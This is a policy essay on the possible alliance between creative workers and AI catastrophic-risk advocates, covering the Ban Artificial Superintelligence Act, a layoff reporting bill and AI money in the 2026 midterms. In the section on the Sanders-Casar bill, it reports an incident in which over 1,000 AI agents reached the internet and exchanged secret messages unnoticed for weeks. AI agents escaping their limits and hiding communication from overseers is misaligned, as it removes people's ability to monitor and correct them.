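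The Writers Guild of America East now also offers its members free software from Cloak that scrambles scripts so that most AI models can't read them but producers can (Phillips, 2026, *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*). The union's president, Tom Fontana, said members would no longer need to worry that a script they sent to an agent might be used to train an AI model.

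Requiring AI companies to license their training data would not prevent superintelligence. A company rich enough to build it can probably afford licenses, and Anthropic stayed in business after agreeing to pay authors $1.5 billion. A model trained entirely on licensed books could also be just as dangerous as one trained on pirated copies.

Catastrophic-risk advocates want much more drastic measures. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, thinks even the slowdown that AI companies proposed in September doesn't go far enough.

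A halt to superintelligence might not help illustrators. In 2022, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the original Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, over 160 times as much. Some people who fear extinction also want investors to move money from general AI into narrow tools that do one job well. Image generators are narrow tools, so this shift could make illustrators worse off.

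Neither remedy solves the other group's problem, but a government could adopt both. They conflict mainly when artists' income depends on the growth of AI. If a license paid musicians 2% of an AI company's revenue, they would receive $2 million when revenue was $100 million and $20 million when it was $1 billion. They would therefore have a reason to oppose any limit on computing power that held the company back. A right to refuse would not give them that reason, so consent is a safer demand than a share of revenue for a campaign that hopes to include people like Krueger.

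Creative workers and catastrophic-risk advocates both use the phrase "human control", but they mean different things by it. In Hollywood it usually means that a person makes the creative decisions, while in AI safety it means that people can correct an AI system or switch it off.

Barmack describes a case that fits both meanings. He says Hollywood's debate about AI has been mostly about costs, such as cheaper visual effects and smaller crews, while the September warnings were about control. Studios are now giving AI agents login credentials to systems that may hold unreleased films, talent contracts and salaries. An agent that failed to follow instructions could leak an actor's pay or release a film early. That would be a small accident to people who fear extinction, but it would have the same cause as the disasters they warn about. It would also give a studio a selfish reason to want AI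 systems that follow instructions.

Here the core disagreement is over whether companies should develop more powerful AI at all. License fees, notice periods and the size of model a law covers are secondary, so the allies can bargain over them. Each side can also support the other's remedy, because a safety group loses very little by endorsing a law requiring consent for training, and an actor loses nothing obvious if nobody builds superintelligence.

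### Can artists trust safety advocates?

An illustrator whose pictures helped train an AI model may not want advice from the people who built it. Many safety advocates have worked for AI companies, and some, like Hubinger, still do. Others have financial ties to these companies. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much AI safety research, also invested.

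Loi and colleagues think money has given safety advocates too much influence over policy. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, directed to AI safety research. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's fellowship program placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this direct institutional influence. But Heinrich had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which probably better explains why he got the role.

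They also argue that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to worry about. Profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so the worry costs a company nothing in the near term. This is a fair criticism of a company that funds safety research and changes nothing else, but it doesn't apply to a campaign to ban superintelligence, which several of these companies are trying to build. Tallinn's institute campaigns for that ban.

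The skeptics also have interests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, wanted people to focus on current problems instead of speculative ones. Executives at two of the largest AI developers would probably not have argued against extinction talk if it were simply good for business.

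A proposal's cost to the companies is a better test of its advocates than their employment history. Publishing a safety plan costs the companies little, but liability, audits or a ban could cost them a great deal. By this standard, artists had good reason to trust the sponsors of SB 1047 and have less reason to be impressed when a chief executive calls for a slowdown.

Part of this dispute concerns a core belief about who should have authority over AI. Loi and colleagues want parliaments, workplaces and affected communities to decide, and distrust solutions designed by technical experts. Suspicion of particular groups is easier to address than a difference in core beliefs. Safety organizations could publish their donors, refuse money from people who own shares in AI companies, and share control of joint campaigns. The Pro-Human AI Coalition could start by giving a union a seat on its steering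 committee.

### What each side could offer the other

The table sorts six policies by whom they would help. Entries marked "probably" are inferred from a group's interests, and the others are based on what people have said or done. The letter that Fuster (2026) describes in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act.

| Policy | Who gains | Who is mostly indifferent | Who objects |
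|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of training data | Copyright owners and creative workers. Phillips reports that four unions oppose unlicensed training. | Probably most catastrophic-risk advocates | OpenAI, which is defending its training in court |
| Replica rights | Performers. Fuster reports that SAG-AFTRA members signed a letter for the NO FAKES Act. | Probably most catastrophic-risk advocates, though Americans for Responsible Innovation defended Tennessee's law | The Motion Picture Association, which opposed California's bills in 2024 |
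| Notice of layoffs caused by AI | Probably employees in offices and call centers | Probably freelance artists, who have no employer to notify them | Probably large employers |
| Developer liability | Victims of AI disasters. SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI Safety's political arm backed SB 1047. | Probably copyright owners, since SB 1047 did not cover training data | Google, Meta and OpenAI, in letters against SB 1047 |
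| Testing before release | Parents and catastrophic-risk advocates, who both won promises of it in the Pro-Human AI Declaration | Probably copyright owners | Probably small developers, who would find tests hardest to afford |
| Ban on superintelligence | Catastrophic-risk advocates. PauseAI and SAG-AFTRA signed the Declaration, which includes a conditional ban. | Probably illustrators, who compete with much smaller models | President Trump, who wants to stay ahead of China. Richards and colleagues reject controls like those on nuclear research. |

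The obvious trade is for safety groups to campaign for licensing and replica rights while creative unions campaign for testing and liability. Neither side would have to change its mind about extinction, and each is indifferent to most of the policies the other wants.

Creative workers and safety groups would bring different things to such a deal. The replica letter drew 16,000 signatures, more than twice as many as the petition for SB 1047, although that petition concerned only one state. If all the signatories belonged to SAG-AFTRA, they would make up about a tenth of its members. Actors will evidently sign a letter supporting a law that protects their own faces, and their leaders will endorse a law on testing, but nobody knows how many members would call a senator about the testing law. Safety groups have fewer people but more money and technical staff, which a union could use to check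 what an AI company has trained on.

Disclosure of training data might suit both sides without either having to make a concession. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* includes a petition to make AI companies reveal what data they used. Writers want the information so that they can demand payment. A safety inspector could use the same records to check whether a model's training data included dangerous biology.

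Information about layoffs would also be useful to both creative workers and catastrophic-risk advocates. American employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff, and in November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Unions could use the reports in bargaining, and catastrophic-risk advocates could use them to see how quickly AI was taking over skilled work, including AI research.

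## What public opposition has done for safety legislation

In a May 2025 poll, more than 70% of likely American voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. That December, President Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Nathan Sanders (a data scientist, not the senator) and Schneier point out in *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) that Trump was defying many elected leaders of his own party as well as the voters. Majority support expressed only in polls evidently does not always decide policy.

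### When business usually wins

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, an investor buys a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people may lose their jobs, but voters rarely follow the rules. Culpepper found that managers mostly got the rules they wanted, more through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference to their expertise than through campaign donations. Business did worse on subjects that voters followed closely, such as executive pay, because politicians could gain votes by opposing business.

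AI safety law drew little public attention until 2026. Hardly any voters have a view on whether a law should apply to models starting at 10^26 computing operations of training, but the companies that train such models do, and they can lobby legislators. SB 53, California's 2025 safety law, passed after its author had weakened it to reduce opposition. Lobbyists have much more difficulty managing a rezoning hearing where a hundred angry people speak.

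Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gave a bleaker account in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did in the following years. After accounting for what affluent people and organized interest groups wanted, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent Americans supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

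The main criticism of Gilens and Page's result is that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Gilens and Page also averaged over many subjects, including plenty that few voters cared about, so their result is compatible with Culpepper's claim that the public has more influence when it pays attention. If he is right, campaigners have more to gain from making AI an issue people vote on than from making more people worry about it.

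### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He and Casar unveiled the bill itself on September 23.

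Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize what it would do:

- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models;
- give that agency, a cabinet-level department, the job of monitoring advanced systems, supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence;
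- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution;
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. A system would qualify if it could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also qualify.

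Another clause bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. These characteristics include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban applies to systems that a company uses only internally, which the federal review in Sanders's data center moratorium might not have covered.

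### How the bill joins labor and catastrophe

Sanders and Casar have both warned of mass job loss. Earlier in 2026, Casar urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with working people against companies that will make "a few billionaires into trillionaires" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). But neither the sponsors' summary of the bill nor the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), mentions jobs. The announcement focuses on machines that humans cannot control and on recent accidents. In one, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

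The bill's main connection to labor is that its announcement blames "AI oligarchs", whom a laid-off worker may already resent for other reasons. The economic remedies are in separate bills. In March, Sanders announced a data center moratorium that included a demand that workers share in AI's gains, and in June he proposed a public wealth fund funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

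A pause might still protect more jobs than most labor laws would, since employers could not replace people with models that nobody was allowed to build. But it would do little for workers whom existing models can replace, including many illustrators.

### Who supported the bill and who objected

The bill could put leading AI companies out of business, but some of their employees endorsed it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and did not want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

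The Alliance for Secure AI, which had joined conservatives in asking Trump for safety tests in May, did not endorse the bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said others, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would begin without one.

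*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes the most detailed objection. The first precursor on the bill's list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so the bill would seem to outlaw systems that companies already use. Nobody could develop, possess or fund such a system, and the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

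Reason is probably right about the text. The sponsors might answer that a pause is meant to stop today's most advanced systems, but the precursor clause is a prohibition. A voter who hears "ban superintelligence" also would not expect it to cover a program already on the market. A narrower definition would make the bill easier to defend.

President Trump opposes limits of this kind. At the United Nations in September, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake and that he would call it "superintelligence" from then on. The bill uses that word for the kind of AI it would ban.

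Congress has not passed the bill, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It will expire if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. Casar seems ready to start with a narrower bill. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican support. He had posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research.

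A narrow bill would be easier to explain, but it would still have to define its subject. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code, and a law would have to distinguish that from a system that improves itself.

### The Hawley and Warner bill

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would require much less. Every quarter, large companies and federal agencies would tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, how many jobs they had left unfilled and how many workers they were retraining. The department would publish the results.

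The bill would not prevent any layoffs or make any model safer. A senator can support it without believing that AI will become superintelligent, or even that it will destroy many jobs. Warner is a moderate, and Hawley is a conservative who, according to Understanding AI, put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks.

An official count of jobs lost to AI could change how much attention people pay to AI. The monthly unemployment figure is news partly because the government publishes it on a schedule, and this count would give reporters and candidates a new figure every quarter. The count would be rough, because companies would decide for themselves what had caused a layoff. One company might blame AI to impress investors, while another might call similar cuts a reorganization.

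Hawley, a Republican, has also worked on catastrophic risk, though in a separate bill. In 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, each with a Democratic and a Republican arm, spent money on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Public First, the network around the advocacy group Public First Action, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’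 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million for him. This one House primary took more than a quarter of all the money. Bores finished second, so the safety side lost the race it had spent the most on, despite spending nearly twice as much as its opponents. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network did not gain an ally.

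In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to favorites in safe seats. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

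Some of the reported defeats were not about AI. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). AI groups supplied less than a third of that money. The largest single loss was the crypto industry's $64 million attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

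The elections also gave Democrats control of Congress, with a gain of at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) calls the result a repudiation of Trump and his party. Most Republicans in the closest races lost whether they had money from Leading the Future or from Public First, which suggests the party label hurt them more than anything to do with AI.

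Still, candidates talked about the technology industry far more than before. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which advertisements mentioned the industry's accountability, at a cost of about $60 million by some estimates. For 2020 to 2024, it found only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep up the attack, so it has reason to make the change look large. But the increase is so large that generous counting probably doesn't explain all of it.

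The advertisements mostly linked Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some warned about AI's dangers, children's safety or the use of AI to deny health coverage. One in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for accepting help from an AI super PAC, so the industry's spending had itself become a campaign issue. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns would not pay for so many advertisements without testing the message first. The number of advertisements is good evidence that strategists believed the message would win votes, but weaker evidence that it did.

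*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. This is plausible because voters rejected the industry's position on nearly every local ballot measure the same night. A researcher could test it by comparing the swing toward Democrats in counties with a proposed data center to the swing in similar counties without one.

The results probably made politicians less afraid of AI super PACs. But Culpepper thought donations were a minor source of business influence. When Congress writes definitions, AI companies will still have the experts, and most voters will have stopped paying attention.

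### Two ways to win a safety law

Campaigners who want laws against catastrophic risk disagree about how to use this public anger. Some would campaign on jobs, children and local costs, and expect safety rules to follow. Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, in which extinction came last, supports this approach. Others, including ControlAI in its meetings with British legislators, make the extinction case directly. They have reason to fear that people who join over other issues will settle for a law that does nothing about extinction.

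A campaign with a much more popular message can be slightly less likely to win a law requiring tests for catastrophic risk if the laws it wins are usually about something else. Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign about jobs and children has a 40% chance of getting a law passed, and one in ten such laws would include the tests. Its chance of winning a law with the tests is 4%. If a campaign about extinction has only a 5% chance of getting a law passed, but nine in ten of its laws would include the tests, its chance is 4.5%. If two in ten of the popular campaign's laws included them, its chance would be 8%, nearly twice that of the extinction campaign.

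Laws that American states and towns have already passed give some idea of how often this happens.

| Measure | Main grievance behind it | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Catastrophe | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York, signed in December 2025 | Catastrophe | Similar duties |
| Digital replica laws, California, 2024 | Theft of performers' likenesses | None |
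| SB 243, California, 2025 | Children and suicide | None, though companion chatbots need a procedure for users who talk about suicide |
| Local bans and pauses on data centers | Power, water and land | May slow the growth of computing power |

The two laws with rules on catastrophic risk came from people who argued openly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Unions and child-safety groups also supported SB 53, but others had written the bill to address catastrophic risk. None of the measures won on other grounds has yet led to a rule about catastrophic risk, which counts against the expectation that such rules will follow from those measures on their own.

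Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is the best precedent for getting broad safety law from a campaign about a narrower harm. Molly Russell killed herself in 2017, at 14, after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online, and her father's campaign helped build support for the act. It gave a regulator, Ofcom, powers over fraud and terrorist content as well as harm to children. The act passed six years after her death, so AI laws passed in 2024 and 2025 may not have had enough time to lead to broader ones. But the British act imposed broad duties that a regulator could enforce, while California's chatbot law created no agency that could later examine models for other dangers. For people who favor this indirect route, whether a law on chatbots or layoffs sets up an inspector probably matters more than how strict its first rules are.

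Arguing directly about catastrophe doesn't guarantee a strong law either. SB 53 lets developers choose what goes into their safety plans. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Campaigners who warn of extinction have so far drawn attention to the right danger but haven't built enough public pressure to make the rules demanding.

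The best evidence that the extinction case can produce that pressure comes from September 2026. On September 18, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years before, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan to regulate AI. Cappelletti describes potential presidential candidates rushing to release proposals. They were responding to warnings about catastrophe, but they also knew that voters were angry about data centers, and it is impossible to say which influenced them more.

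The two approaches could complement each other if the same organizations did not have to pursue both. Public anger about power bills can make a legislator willing to oppose the industry, and a safety group can then bring that legislator a bill about testing. This works best if the safety group is open about its purpose. A parent who joined a campaign for children and later learned that its funders mainly feared extinction might reasonably feel used.

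### What happens if worry becomes partisan

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI could end humanity, but by 2026 liberals were more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026.

Liberals became more worried about AI, perhaps because Trump had allied himself with technology companies and Bernie Sanders had made AI one of his main issues. Conservatives did not become less worried. Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that Trump's order against state AI laws defined how the parties divide over AI by serving business at the expense of his populist supporters. People often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. If that happened here, conservatives could still become more or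 less worried, depending on what their leaders tell them.

Democrats cannot pass a strong law alone while Trump is president. Friedman cites an NBC projection of at least 258 Democratic seats in the House. If the party lost none of its Senate seats, it would have at least 54 senators, counting the independents who vote with it. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so about six Republicans would have to join. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need votes from about 13 Republicans in the Senate and 32 in the House.

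A Republican legislator who voted with Sanders against Trump could cite the 44% of conservatives who are worried, but would risk losing a primary. If worry keeps growing among liberals but not conservatives, Democratic candidates will have more reason to campaign against Republicans on extinction, which would make it harder for Republicans to agree with them. The alliance behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration could lose the Republican votes it was meant to bring, even if all its signatories stayed.

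An AI law that only one party supports could be repealed once the other party takes power. Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 without a single Republican vote in Congress. In 2025 Republicans repealed much of it in the same budget bill from which senators had struck the moratorium on state AI laws. Companies that expected an AI law to be repealed would have less reason to change their plans.

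One-party politics would not necessarily unite the left either. In the March 2026 Democratic primary for North Carolina's fourth district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the prominent AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In the race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, faced Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

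The parties are still less divided over jobs and data centers than over Sanders. Progressives and Trump supporters have turned out together against local data center projects. Hawley told an Axios conference that the proposed national moratorium on data centers was getting at "the real concern people have", although he did not endorse it. A left-right alliance would probably agree more easily on layoff reports, protections for children and electricity costs than on a ban on superintelligence. Casar's skinny bill would test whether the alliance can also agree on a measure against catastrophe, especially if a Republican introduces the bill with him.
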